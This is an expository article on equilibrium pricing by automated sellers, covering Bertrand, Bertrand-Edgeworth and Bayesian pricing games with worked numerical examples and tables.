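# Equilibrium pricing by automated sellers with complete and incomplete information about rivals

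## What do sellers know in a pricing game?

In a pricing game, each seller's profit depends on the other sellers' prices, so what sellers charge depends on what they know about one another. A shop that knows what its competitor pays for stock can work out how low the competitor could set its price. Otherwise it has to guess, and the competitor has to guess what the shop will assume. Economists call information complete when every seller knows every seller's costs, capacity and payoffs, and everyone knows that the others know this too. Information is incomplete when at least one seller does not know some such fact about another.

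Economists developed most of this theory with human managers in mind, but many sellers now use software to set prices. An automated seller is a program that takes in data and returns a price. The data usually include rivals' prices, which are publicly posted online, and the seller's own costs, stock and past sales, but not what rivals paid for their goods or how much stock they have left. The program can therefore respond to a rival's price cut within minutes, but it may lack the data that would explain the cut.

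### Best responses and equilibrium

A pricing game consists of a list of sellers, the prices each may charge, and the profit each makes at every combination of prices. For example, suppose two sellers, A and B, offer similar but not identical goods that cost each of them 60 a unit. A charges a and B charges b. A sells 120 − a + b/2 units, so its sales fall by one unit when it raises its price by 1 and rise by half a unit when B raises its price by 1. B's demand has the same form.

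A's profit is (a − 60)(120 − a + b/2). For any given price of B's, one price makes this as large as possible, namely a = 90 + b/4, and that price is A's best response. If B charges 100, A should charge 115. B has the same rule with the letters swapped, and the two rules agree at a single point, where both charge 120 and each earns 3,600. If A alone moved to 110 or to 130, it would earn 3,500. The pair of prices is therefore a Nash equilibrium: a set of strategies from which no seller gains by changing its own strategy alone. It is not the best the two could do together. At 150 each would earn 4,050, but either could then gain by cutting its price. (With identical goods and equal, known costs, undercutting would push the price all the way down to cost, which is the Bertrand result.)

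Some pricing games have no equilibrium in fixed prices. Rasmusen (1996), in *Bertrand Competition Under Uncertainty*, studied sellers who bid for a customer without knowing whether their rivals are bidding, since a rival may have reached its capacity, closed for a holiday or never heard of the sale. Suppose two such sellers have no costs, a buyer will pay up to 100 for one unit, and each seller has an even chance of being absent. If both charged the same price above zero, either could cut its price by a cent and win. If they charged different prices, the cheaper seller could raise its price slightly and still win. If both charged zero, either could earn 50 on average by charging 100, since it would make the sale whenever the other was absent.

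That leaves a mixed strategy, a rule that draws the price at random from a stated distribution. In this example, each seller draws a price between 50 and 100, and the chance of a price no higher than p is 2 − 100/p. Every price in that range earns 50 on average, so a seller has no reason to prefer one to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes a long dispute over whether anyone really randomizes or whether the distribution only describes opponents' uncertainty. Harsanyi's purification theorem made the second interpretation precise. The first is less strange for a program than for a shopkeeper, since a program can easily draw a random number.

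### Unknown rules and unseen moves

When A and B post their prices at the same moment, neither sees what the other is doing. Their information is imperfect, but it can still be complete because both could know the whole game. John Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) defines incomplete information as ignorance of the rules of the game, including payoffs, and imperfect information as ignorance of moves that players or chance have already made. Morris (2018), in *Taking Incomplete Information Seriously*, gives chess as the leading case of perfect information and poker as the leading case of complete but imperfect information. Poker players all know what is in the deck but cannot see each other's cards. He suggests that almost all economic settings of interest involve incomplete information. Reading rivals' websites therefore removes much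 of an automated seller's imperfect information, but it does not directly reveal their costs.

A pricing game still has complete information when sellers are uncertain about demand, as long as none of them has private information about it. Suppose the 120 in the demand formula could turn out to be 100 or 140, with equal probability, and neither seller knows which. Harsanyi removed unknowns of this sort by averaging over them, so that each seller maximises expected profit. In the example, profit rises linearly with the unknown number, so both sellers still charge 120. If A buys a better forecast than B has, the game becomes one of incomplete information.

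### Harsanyi's lottery

Now suppose A does not know B's cost. A's best price depends on B's price, and therefore on what A believes about B's cost. But B's price depends on what B expects A to charge, and therefore on what B thinks A believes, so A has to form a belief about that too, and so on without end. Harsanyi thought this regress was the main reason game theorists had made so little progress with incomplete information. One of his examples was a price contest between two firms that lack precise information about each other's costs or financial resources.

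Harsanyi replaced the chain of beliefs about rivals' beliefs with a random draw. Each seller has a set of possible types, where a type is what the seller privately knows about itself, which here means its marginal cost, its capacity or both. (Harsanyi's own types also covered what a seller knows about its rival.) Before anyone sets a price, chance, which game theorists call nature, draws a type for every seller. The sellers all know the joint probability distribution of the draw, which Harsanyi named the basic probability distribution and economists now call the common prior. Each seller sees only its own type and uses the prior to work out how likely each rival type is, given its own. A strategy is therefore a function that gives a price for each type the seller might have drawn, rather than a single price.

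The regress no longer arises, because everyone knows the rules of the new game, including the lottery. The sellers just don't fully observe nature's move, much as a poker player doesn't see the other hands. This turns incomplete information into complete but imperfect information, which game theorists already knew how to handle. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II*, Harsanyi showed that every Nash equilibrium of the lottery game gives an equilibrium of the original game, and vice versa.

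The lottery that assigns sellers their costs need not be a real event. Harsanyi also described the sellers as draws from populations of firms with different costs. His colleague Reinhard Selten proposed treating each possible type of seller as a separate player who chooses a price in advance. The lottery then determines which of these players trade.

A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of pricing rules, one price for each type, in which each rule is best on average given beliefs about rivals' types. With two sellers, let a(t) be A's price when its type is t, b(u) B's price when its type is u, and π A's profit. The rule a(t) has to satisfy, for every type t:

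a(t) is the price p that maximises Σᵤ Pr(u | t) × π(p, b(u), t, u)

Here Pr(u | t) is the probability, under the common prior, that B is of type u given that A is of type t. The sum is over all of B's types, and B's rule must satisfy the same condition with the roles reversed.

### A rival with two possible costs

Vintila and Roman (2021), in *Bertrand Competition Under Incomplete Information*, set up a game in which one seller's cost is public and the other's is either high or low. In the market above, this could mean that A's cost is still 60 and both sellers know it, while B's cost is equally likely to be 30 or 90 and only B knows which.

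B's best response is to charge 60 plus half its cost plus a/4. A must set one price without knowing which of two possible costs B has. Because A's profit is linear in b, its best response depends only on the average of B's two possible prices, and is a = 90 + (average b)/4. B's cost averages 60, so its price averages 90 + a/4. Substituting this into A's best response gives a = 120. B then charges 105 if its cost is 30 and 135 if its cost is 90.

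| B's cost | A's price if A knows it | B's price if A knows it | A's price if A does not | B's price if A does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 116 | 104 | 120 | 105 |
| 90 | 124 | 136 | 120 | 135 |

The low-cost B charges 105, but it would charge 104 if A knew B's cost. A has to allow for a high-cost B, so it charges 120 instead of 116, which lets the low-cost B charge slightly more. B's price therefore depends on what B would have charged if its cost were high, which is why a strategy must cover every type even though B knows its own. B's price also depends on A's beliefs. If the probability of a high cost is q, A charges 116 + 8q, so B has to take q into account even though it knows both sellers' costs. Average prices are the same in both halves of the table because demand is linear.

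Economists look at such a game from three points in time. Ex ante, before the draw, B expects to earn 3,825. At the interim stage B knows its own cost but A does not, and B's expected profit is either 5,625 or 2,025. Ex post, with all costs in the open, A may have regrets: against the low-cost B it has earned 3,150 and would have done slightly better at 116.25. Sellers set prices at the interim stage. Harsanyi showed, though, that a rule which maximises ex ante profit also maximises interim profit for every type, apart from types that have no chance of occurring, so the pricing rule comes out the same from either standpoint. The standpoint does matter for decisions that come before pricing, such as whether to let rivals see one's costs. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same Latin terms for something else, namely how far the players have got in making and revealing their choices.)

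In this example costs are private, meaning that a seller can learn nothing about its own cost from a rival's signal. A could still learn something useful about B from B's invoices. Costs are common when all sellers share one uncertain cost. For example, suppose A and B are importers who will both owe a customs duty that the government has not yet announced, and each has made its own forecast. A should then revise its estimate of its own cost if it sees B's forecast, and it can learn about the duty even from a low price set by B. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1996), in *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*, allow for such cases by having nature make an additional draw that affects payoffs and that sellers may not be able to infer from their own types.

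Private costs need not be independent. Two bakers may each know their own flour bill exactly, and a baker with a high bill will suspect that the other has one too. The costs are still private, and the conditional probability in the formula accounts for this dependence.

### Do sellers share a prior?

The lottery works only if all the sellers agree on its odds. They must have the "same model of the world", as Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz put it, and differ only in what each has seen of it. Critics have attacked this assumption more often than any other part of the method. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists let people differ in their tastes but not in their probabilities, when the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each person.

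Without a shared prior, some of the regress of beliefs about beliefs returns. Suppose A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B has high costs, rather than 50 per cent. If B knows this, A charges 122.40. If B mistakenly thinks A's estimate is 50 per cent, and A knows this, A charges 122.25. The difference is tiny in this market, but calculating A's price now requires specifying what B thinks A believes about B's costs.

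Harsanyi defends the common prior by arguing that rational people can differ in their probabilities only because they have had different information. Aumann (1976) restated this view in *Agreeing to Disagree* and showed that it has an awkward consequence. He called a fact common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. If two people start from the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Yet people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. Aumann granted that this might count against the common prior, but did not think it settled the matter, since each person may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning. *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* raises a different objection to a later paper of Aumann's. It argues that if types only encode what people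 now believe about each other, there never was a prior stage, and an assumption about it has no clear meaning. That seems right for a firm that has always known its own costs, and it makes the prior look more like a modelling device than a description of anything.

Another defence appeals to experience. Sellers who meet often enough to learn one another's pricing rules will tend to learn the distribution of costs too, and Dekel and colleagues conclude that an equilibrium in which sellers predict each other's rules correctly but disagree about that distribution is hard to justify as the result of learning. They add that they are not arguing for the common prior as such. Their argument is strongest when players see both the actions and nature's draw after each round. An automated seller typically sees its rivals' prices but never learns their costs, so mistaken beliefs can survive more easily.

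It is not obvious how much the common prior assumption rules out. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, proved that if the players in a finite model merely agree on which states are possible, another finite model with a common prior reproduces their beliefs about beliefs up to any chosen finite level. That model may need many more types than the original, though, and applied models rarely have many. Morris complained in 2018 that economists had taken Harsanyi's general method and gone "straight back" to small, simple sets of types, which make strong, unstated assumptions about common knowledge. The example above makes such assumptions, since B knows that A thinks the odds are even, A knows that B knows this, and so on. For pricing models, this is probably a more serious worry than the common prior. Harsanyi, in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian'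 Players, Part III*, advised using a common prior unless the situation gives a special reason not to, and he extended the theory to cover cases where there is such a reason.

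## What prices follow when costs and capacities are known?

When each seller has only one possible type, everyone knows every cost and capacity. Sellers then don't need to form beliefs about them, and equilibrium prices depend only on costs, capacities and demand.

### Equal costs

In Bertrand competition, sellers of the same good set prices at the same time, and the one with the lowest price serves the whole market. Suppose A and B both have a cost of 60 per unit, buyers want 120 − p units when the lowest price is p, and sellers who tie split the market. If both charge 80, each sells 20 units and earns 400. If A charged 79.99 instead, it would sell all 40 units and earn almost 800. Undercutting is also profitable at any other shared price above 60. If the prices differ and both are above 60, the seller with the higher price earns nothing and would do better to undercut. If one seller charges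 60 and the other charges more, the one charging 60 could make a profit by raising its price slightly. In equilibrium, therefore, both charge 60.

Economists call this result the Bertrand paradox because it implies that two sellers are enough to eliminate all market power. *Bertrand under Uncertainty* (Lagerlöf, 2016) lists several features that restore some of that power, including unequal costs, capacity limits and differentiated products.

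The equilibrium also has a technical weakness, which Kartik (2010) points out in *A Note on Undominated Bertrand Equilibria*. Charging 60 is weakly dominated, meaning that some other price never does worse and sometimes does better. A seller that charges 60 earns nothing whatever its rival does, whereas one that charges 61 earns something if the rival charges more. Pricing at cost is also not always the only equilibrium. Kaplan and Wettstein (2000), in *The possibility of mixed-strategy equilibria*, found that mixed equilibria with positive profits exist if and only if revenue can grow without bound. For example, suppose sellers have no costs and buyers will take one unit at any price. If each seller draws its price so that the chance of exceeding p is 10/p, for every p above 10, then every such price earns 10 on average. This equilibrium disappears if there is a limit to what buyers will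 pay, so it matters little in practice.

### Unequal costs

If A's cost falls to 30 while B's stays at 60, A can keep B out of the market with any price up to 60. A would charge 75 as a monopolist, so it chooses the highest price that keeps B out, which is 60. It sells 60 units and earns 1,800. If B's cost were 80, A could charge its monopoly price of 75 and earn 2,025. Economists call a cost advantage that large a drastic innovation. In general, the seller with the lowest cost serves the whole market and charges the second-lowest cost or its own monopoly price, whichever is lower.

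This is a standard textbook result, but B's price has been hard to specify. If B also charges 60, the two split the market and A earns only 900. A would then earn more by charging slightly less than 60, but 59.99 is worse than 59.999, and so on, so A has no best price. Economists have avoided this problem by allowing only prices in whole cents, by accepting an approximate equilibrium, or by assuming that all buyers go to the more efficient seller in a tie.

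Blume (2003) showed in *Bertrand without fudge* that none of this is necessary. If A charges exactly 60 and B draws its price uniformly from a short range starting at 60, such as 60 to 61, the chance of a tie is zero. If A raised its price to 60.10, it would earn slightly more when it won, but B would undercut it one time in ten, and A's average profit would fall from 1,800 to about 1,623. B earns nothing, but no other price would earn it a profit while A charges 60.

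Similar constructions support any market price above 30 and up to 60. At a price of 45, for example, B would draw its price from a range just above 45, which is safe only because A charges less and B therefore never has to sell at a loss. Such strategies are weakly dominated for B. Kartik proved that in every equilibrium without dominated strategies, A sells to the whole market at 60. *Revisiting Bertrand Competition with Captive Customers*, a summary of work by Myatt and Ronayne published in 2025, objects that a price equal to its own cost is itself weakly dominated for the second-cheapest seller. This objection is fair for textbooks in which B charges exactly 60, but it does not apply to Blume's equilibrium, where B charges exactly 60 with probability zero.

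### Why capacity limits can rule out fixed prices

So far each seller could supply everyone. In Bertrand-Edgeworth competition sellers have limited capacity, so a dearer seller may serve the buyers left over. What remains for it is its residual demand: the demand left after cheaper rivals have sold all they can. (A stock that has to last many periods poses a harder problem, since a unit sold today is not there to sell tomorrow.)

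Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar (2009), in *Price and Capacity Competition*, study a simple case with internet service providers in mind. Buyers want 1 unit in total and will pay up to 1 per unit. Supplying them costs nothing once the capacity exists. If the two sellers' capacities add up to 1 or less, both charge 1, because each can sell everything it has at that price and gains nothing by undercutting. If each seller could serve the whole market alone, the price falls to zero, as in Bertrand competition without capacity limits.

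Between these extremes, no equilibrium in fixed prices exists, for much the same reasons as in Rasmusen's example of sellers who may be absent. Suppose the larger seller can supply 0.8 units and the smaller 0.6. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller could charge slightly more without losing a sale. Together they can supply 1.4 units, so if they charge the same price above zero, at least one has unused capacity and would gain by undercutting the other. If both charge zero, the larger seller could instead charge 1 and sell 0.4 units to the buyers the smaller one cannot serve.

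Francis Edgeworth, who analysed such markets in the 1890s, concluded that prices would never settle. Suppose both sellers in this market start at 1 and take turns undercutting each other. The larger seller can always earn 0.4 by charging 1 and selling to the buyers its rival can't supply. If it undercuts, it sells 0.8 units, which brings in more than 0.4 only while the price is above 0.5. Once the price reaches 0.5, the larger seller goes back to 1. The smaller seller then raises its price to just under 1, and the undercutting starts again.

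### The mixed equilibrium

An equilibrium does exist if sellers can randomize. Write F_small(p) for the chance that the smaller seller charges no more than p, and F_large(p) for the same chance for the larger one. When the larger seller charges p, it sells 0.4 units if its rival is cheaper and 0.8 if its rival is dearer. The smaller seller sells 0.2 or 0.6. Their average profits are

larger seller: p × (0.8 − 0.4 F_small(p))

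smaller seller: p × (0.6 − 0.4 F_large(p))

As in Rasmusen's example, a seller must earn the same on average from every price it sometimes charges. A seller charging the highest of these prices sells only to the buyers left over by cheaper rivals, so that price must be 1, the most buyers will pay.

The larger seller can guarantee itself 0.4 by charging 1, and it will never charge less than 0.5, since even a full 0.8 units would then bring in less than 0.4. The smaller seller can therefore earn practically 0.3 by charging just under 0.5 and selling all its 0.6 units. That is more than the 0.2 it would get from leftovers at a price of 1, so it must earn at least 0.3 in equilibrium and cannot be the seller that depends on leftovers at the top. The larger seller is, and its profit is exactly 0.4. The lowest price is then 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and the smaller seller earns 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Setting the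 two profit formulas equal to these amounts and solving gives

F_small(p) = (0.8p − 0.4) / (0.4p)

F_large(p) = (0.6p − 0.3) / (0.4p)

for prices from 0.5 up to 1. F_small reaches 1 at the top of the range, but F_large reaches only 0.75, so the larger seller charges exactly 1 with probability 0.25.

| Price | Chance that the smaller seller is cheaper | Larger seller's average sales | Chance that the larger seller is cheaper | Smaller seller's average sales |
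|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.375 |
| Just under 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

In each row, price times average sales comes to 0.4 for the larger seller and 0.3 for the smaller. The two always sell 1 unit between them, so buyers pay 0.70 a unit on average. The larger seller's mean price is about 0.77 and the smaller one's is about 0.69. The larger seller charges more because it has more buyers left when its rival undercuts it. However, Somogyi, Vergote and Virag's *Price competition with capacity uncertainty* cites ample evidence that larger sellers charge less in real markets.

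Extra capacity can add nothing to a seller's profit, or even reduce it. The larger seller would earn the same 0.4 with a capacity of only 0.4, since the two sellers could then just cover the market and both would charge 1. The smaller seller would earn more, 0.3125, if it cut its capacity from 0.6 to 0.5, because the larger seller would have more demand left to serve and would compete less fiercely.

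Osborne and Pitchik (1986), in *Price Competition in a Capacity-Constrained Duopoly*, solved the problem for two sellers with equal costs when demand falls as the price rises. They again found fixed prices when capacity is very scarce or very plentiful and a mixed equilibrium, generally unique, in between. They interpret its random prices as sales. Under common assumptions about demand, the larger seller tends to charge either its top price or a substantially discounted one, while the smaller seller charges low prices most of the time.

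It is less clear that sellers would stick to the prices they draw. If the larger seller draws 0.60 and the smaller 0.90, the larger one will regret not charging 0.89. *Capacity precommitment and price competition yield the Cournot outcome* (Moreno and Ubeda, 2006) notes that such regret casts doubt on mixed equilibria wherever firms can easily change their prices. The objection is especially strong for automated sellers, and it makes Edgeworth's endless undercutting seem more plausible. *Bertrand-Edgeworth Competition in Experimental Markets* compared sellers' behaviour in the laboratory with four theories: competitive pricing, Edgeworth cycles, the mixed equilibrium and tacit collusion. None fitted completely, but Edgeworth cycles predicted prices best.

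### More sellers and different costs

With more than two sellers, prices depend on whether the others could supply the whole market without the largest. If four sellers each have a capacity of 0.35, the total is again 1.4 units. Any three of them can supply 1.05 units, so a seller that raises its price has no leftover buyers, and the price falls to zero. If three equal sellers share the same total, any two can supply only 0.93 units, and prices are random again. De Francesco and Salvadori (2020), in *Bertrand-Edgeworth oligopoly*, give the general condition for sellers with equal costs. No equilibrium in fixed prices exists if the largest seller's share of total capacity exceeds both the elasticity of demand at the competitive price and the share of total capacity that would stand idle if the price equaled cost. The largest seller then earns what it could make from leftover demand if all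 its rivals sold their full capacity.

The price distributions are harder to determine, and complete information doesn't always yield a single prediction. De Francesco and Salvadori (2016), in *Bertrand-Edgeworth games under triopoly*, found that three sellers can have a continuum of mixed equilibria, and that a seller may skip some prices in the middle of its range.

Deneckere and Kovenock (1988), in *Capacity-Constrained Price Competition when Unit Costs Differ*, model two sellers that differ in cost as well as capacity. Prices are fixed if capacity is so scarce that both sellers sell all they have, or if the low-cost seller can serve everyone at a price equal to its rival's cost and prefers that to serving only the customers its rival can't. Otherwise prices are random. Changes in cost and capacity affect prices differently in this model. A tariff raises a foreign seller's cost and a quota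 cuts its capacity, and as long as both sellers stay in the market, no quota produces the same distribution of prices as a tariff.

### When sellers choose their capacity first

Sellers also have to choose their capacities. Suppose buyers again want 120 − p units, each unit of capacity costs 15 to build, and production costs nothing more. In Augustin Cournot's older model, sellers choose quantities and the price adjusts until everything sells. If B supplies 35 units, A's profit from supplying q units is (120 − 35 − q − 15) × q, which is largest when q is also 35. The same is true for B, so each supplies 35 units, the price is 50, and each earns 1,225.

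Kreps and Scheinkman showed in 1983 that price competition can lead to the same outcome. In their game, two sellers build capacity, observe what the other has built, and then set prices. In the example, both build 35 units and charge 50. Neither gains by cutting its price, since each already sells everything it has. If A raised its price to 60, it would sell only 120 − 60 − 35 = 25 units, and its revenue would fall from 1,750 to 1,500. Building more would also leave A worse off. With 40 units, it would have to accept a price of 45 to sell them all, and its profit would fall from 1,225 to 1,200. If A built more than 42.5 units, the sellers would randomize their prices, and A's revenue would stay at about 1,806 however much it built. If sellers could add capacity instantly, the price would drop to 15.

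The calculation for a price of 60 assumes that B's 35 units go to the buyers who value them most, which economists call efficient rationing. Osborne and Pitchik justify this calculation differently. They suppose that the buyers are all alike and that the cheaper seller rations its stock with a rule such as "two per customer", because that leaves its rival the least profit. Under proportional rationing, B's units instead go to a random selection of the people willing to pay B's price. At a price of 50 there are 70 such buyers, if each wants one unit, and B serves half of them. That leaves half of the 60 people who would pay 60, so A can sell 30 units at that price and take 1,800. This is more than the 1,750 it takes at 50, so charging 50 is no longer an equilibrium.

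Davidson and Deneckere (1986), in *Long-Run Competition in Capacity, Short-Run Competition in Price, and the Cournot Model*, made this objection and concluded that the Cournot outcome is unlikely to emerge from such markets. They expect more competition than in Cournot's model, with sellers of unequal size charging different prices. The objection is serious because proportional rationing seems the more natural assumption for a shop that serves customers in the order they arrive. It doesn't apply to the example with capacities of 0.8 and 0.6, because every buyer there is willing to pay the same amount, so it makes no difference who is served first.

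According to Boccard and Wauthy (2000), the claim that committing to limited capacity softens price competition is much less controversial than the claim that it produces exactly the Cournot outcome. *Consumer Rationing and Cournot Outcomes* (Lepore and Shafran, 2013) reports experiments in which two sellers chose capacities and then prices. The rationing rule affected prices but had no significant effect on capacities. Deneckere and Kovenock found a separate problem with the Cournot result, which arises even under efficient rationing. When production costs differ, the low-cost seller often does better by building a lot of capacity and pricing its rival out of the market.

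Other trading rules remove the need for a rationing rule. In Moreno and Ubeda's model, each seller names the lowest price it will accept, and every seller that trades receives the market-clearing price, as in the Spanish electricity market. Every equilibrium in fixed strategies gives the Cournot outcome. In *Bertrand and the long run* (Burguet and Sákovics, 2016), sellers can offer each buyer a personal price. The equilibrium is unique and doesn't depend on a rationing rule. When sellers also choose how much to invest, the outcome is more competitive than Cournot's.

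Sellers that choose their capacities well may never need to randomize their prices. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the two sellers' equilibrium capacities add up to exactly the 1 unit that buyers want, and both charge a price of 1. If capacity costs 0.5 per unit, for instance, any split that gives the smaller seller at least a third is an equilibrium. The threat of random price cuts deters both sellers from building more. Random prices can still appear when demand changes faster than capacity. Osborne and Pitchik suggest that sellers who build for average demand will charge steady, high prices in booms and hold random sales in slumps.

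### Differentiated products

With identical goods, a seller can gain or lose a whole block of buyers by changing its price by a cent, which is what causes the trouble with ties and fixed prices. The trouble goes away if buyers have different tastes and each seller has enough capacity to serve everyone who chooses it. A common way to model this is logit demand. Each buyer picks one product or buys nothing, and a random element of taste affects the choice. If A charges a and B charges b, A's share of buyers is

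s_A = exp((v_A − a)/μ) / [1 + exp((v_A − a)/μ) + exp((v_B − b)/μ)]

Here v_A and v_B measure the quality of the two products, and the 1 stands for buying nothing. The number μ measures how much tastes vary. When it is small, buyers care mostly about quality and price, so nearly all of them choose the better deal.

If A's cost is c_A, it earns (a − c_A) × s_A per potential buyer. A small price rise earns more on each sale, but it reduces A's share at the rate s_A(1 − s_A)/μ. At the best price the two effects cancel out:

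s_A − (a − c_A) × s_A(1 − s_A)/μ = 0

Dividing by s_A and rearranging gives the first-order condition

a = c_A + μ/(1 − s_A)

A therefore adds a margin to its cost, and the margin is larger when tastes vary more or when A has a larger share. B's condition has the same form. Because each share depends on both prices, the two conditions must be solved together, usually by computer.

Suppose both products have a quality of 2, both sellers have a cost of 1, and μ is 0.25. In equilibrium both charge about 1.47 and each serves 47 per cent of potential buyers. If they acted as a single monopolist, they would charge about 1.92. If B's cost rises to 1.20, its price rises to about 1.61 and A's to about 1.53. B still serves 39 per cent of potential buyers, though it would sell nothing if the goods were identical.

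B's cost does not appear in A's first-order condition and affects A only through B's price, which helps determine A's share. If A knows the demand formula and can see B's current price, it can therefore work out its best response without knowing B's cost. A needs to know B's cost only if it has to predict B's price before seeing it.

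## How do sellers price when rivals' costs are unknown?

In a sealed tender, or whenever sellers set prices simultaneously, each has to predict its rivals' prices, which depend on their costs. Hansen (1988), in *Auctions with Endogenous Quantity*, studied this problem for sellers who bid for the right to supply a market. Spulber (1995), in *Bertrand Competition When Rivals' Costs Are Unknown*, modeled it as Bertrand competition.

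In both versions, several sellers offer the same good, and the one with the lowest price serves the whole market. Each seller's cost per unit is drawn independently from a distribution they all know, and each sees only its own cost. F(c) is the probability that a cost is at most c, and f(c) is the density. Because a cost can take any value in a range, the equilibrium doesn't need random prices.

### The pricing rule

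Suppose there are n sellers and all of a seller's rivals use the same rule p(c), which gives a higher price for a higher cost. Let φ(p) be the cost at which this rule gives the price p. A seller that charges p undercuts a particular rival if the rival's cost is above φ(p), which has probability 1 − F(φ(p)). It has to undercut all n − 1 rivals, so its expected profit is

(p − c) × D(p) × [1 − F(φ(p))]^(n − 1)

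This is the margin times demand times the chance of being cheapest. A small price rise increases the margin but reduces the other two. At the best price, the percentage gain in the margin equals the sum of the two percentage losses:

1/(p − c) = −D′(p)/D(p) + (n − 1) f(φ(p)) φ′(p) / [1 − F(φ(p))]

In equilibrium the seller uses the same rule as its rivals, so φ(p) is its own cost c, and φ′(p) is 1/p′(c). Substituting these and rearranging gives a differential equation for the rule:

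p′(c) = (n − 1) × f(c)/[1 − F(c)] × (p − c) D(p) / [D(p) + (p − c) D′(p)]

The equation gives the slope of the pricing rule at each cost, so solving it also requires knowing the price at one cost. That price is known for a seller with the highest possible cost, which always loses the sale and charges exactly its cost. If the rule set a higher price, this seller could gain by cutting it slightly and sometimes winning.

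Prices rise with cost because a higher price always means lower expected sales, and a low-cost seller loses more profit from a lost sale than a high-cost seller does. If a price rise is worthwhile for the low-cost seller, it is also worthwhile for the high-cost seller. Each seller prices above its cost because there is always some chance that every rival has a higher cost, so adding a small margin raises its expected profit above zero. It prices below the monopoly price because a small cut from that price barely changes its profit if it wins the sale but makes winning more likely.

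Fixed prices failed in some of the earlier examples because a one-cent cut could win a whole block of buyers. Here a rival's price could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so a one-cent cut barely changes the chance of winning. Spulber describes this as private information removing the discontinuity in Bertrand's model. A seller has one best price for each cost, and rivals could predict that price if they knew the seller's cost. Harsanyi's purification theorem interprets mixed strategies in much the same way.

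If the buyer wants a fixed quantity, the model is a first-price sealed-bid auction with the roles reversed, in which the lowest bidder wins and receives its own bid. A bidder in this auction weighs a higher price only against a lower chance of winning. Rasmusen notes that a seller facing ordinary demand also sells less when it wins at a higher price, so it charges less than it would in the auction. He compares this seller to a risk-averse bidder. The comparison works because the benefit from winning rises less than proportionally with the margin in both cases. He also notes that one side of the market usually chooses an auction's rules, whereas price competition normally has no designer. Hansen suggested such auctions as an alternative to the usual models of price-setting oligopoly, in which sellers must know a great deal about one another.

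### A case with an exact formula

The differential equation has no simple solution for most cost distributions, but Lagerlöf found a family of cases where it does. Prices and costs lie between 0 and 1, demand is (1 − p)^s, and costs follow the distribution F(c) = 1 − (1 − c)^x. When s is 0, buyers want a fixed quantity. When s is 1, demand is linear, and higher values make demand more elastic. When x is 1, all costs are equally likely, and higher values make low costs more likely. For whole-number values of x, Lagerlöf suggests imagining that each seller has x research laboratories, that each laboratory finds a production method with a random cost, and that the seller uses the cheapest method.

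To find the equilibrium, guess that the rule is a straight line, p(c) = 1 − r(1 − c), and solve for r. If rivals use this rule, the chance that a particular rival charges more than p is [(1 − p)/r]^x. Leaving out a constant, the seller's expected profit is

(p − c) × (1 − p)^m, where m = x(n − 1) + s

This is largest at p = (1 + mc)/(m + 1), which is the rule we guessed if r = m/(m + 1). The equilibrium is therefore

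p(c) = 1 − r(1 − c), with r = [x(n − 1) + s] / [x(n − 1) + s + 1]

The profit formula applies only to prices that rivals might also charge. The lowest of these is 1 − r, and a seller that prices below it gives up margin without winning more often. Höhener and Bichler (2026) proved in *Stability Beyond Minty* that the equilibrium rule is a straight line only for this family of cost distributions.

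The number of rivals, their likely costs and the elasticity of demand affect the rule only through m. When x is 1, for example, an extra rival changes a seller's price as much as raising s by 1. The margin is (1 − c)/(m + 1), so sellers with the lowest costs have the largest margins. A monopolist's margin would be (1 − c)/(s + 1).

With two sellers, linear demand and equally likely costs, m is 2 and the rule is p(c) = (1 + 2c)/3. A seller with a cost of 0.25 should charge 0.50. The table shows what it would earn at other prices if its rival followed the rule.

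| Price | Margin | Demand | Chance of being cheapest | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.083 | 0.667 | 1.00 | 0.056 |
| 0.40 | 0.150 | 0.600 | 0.90 | 0.081 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.75 | 0.094 |
| 0.60 | 0.350 | 0.400 | 0.60 | 0.084 |
| 0.625 (monopoly price) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.56 | 0.079 |

The same rule works in the earlier market where buyers want 120 − p units, if costs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 120. A seller with a cost of 60 then charges 80. Two sellers known to have that cost would charge 60, but this difference doesn't show that uncertainty about costs raises prices, because the seller with the lowest cost also earns a margin when costs are known and unequal.

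Once sellers see each other's prices, they may want to change their own. If one seller has a cost of 0.25 and the other 0.40, they charge 0.50 and 0.60, but the second would have earned more by charging 0.49. The model therefore suits sealed quotes better than online prices that a program can revise every few minutes. If sellers of identical goods kept publicly undercutting each other, the market would look more like an open auction.

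### More sellers and more elastic demand

With linear demand and equally likely costs, the rule for n sellers is p(c) = (1 + nc)/(n + 1).

| Sellers | Price at a cost of 0.25 | Average lowest cost | Average market price | Each seller's expected profit before it learns its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.027 |
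| 10 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.007 |

Adding sellers lowers the market price in two ways. Each seller accepts a smaller margin at any given cost, and the lowest cost among the sellers is likely to be lower. Going from two sellers to four lowers the average price by about 0.20, and roughly two-thirds of that drop comes from lower costs. An economist who saw only the prices could easily attribute the whole drop to smaller margins.

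The sellers' combined profit barely changes at first, at 0.111 with two sellers, 0.113 with three and 0.107 with four, because lower costs and higher sales offset most of the loss in margins. If costs were equal and known, a second seller would earn nothing and could not recover even a small cost of entry. In this model, a third seller expects to earn 0.038, so it would enter if entry cost less than that. Spulber also found that sellers expect positive profits and have an incentive to enter.

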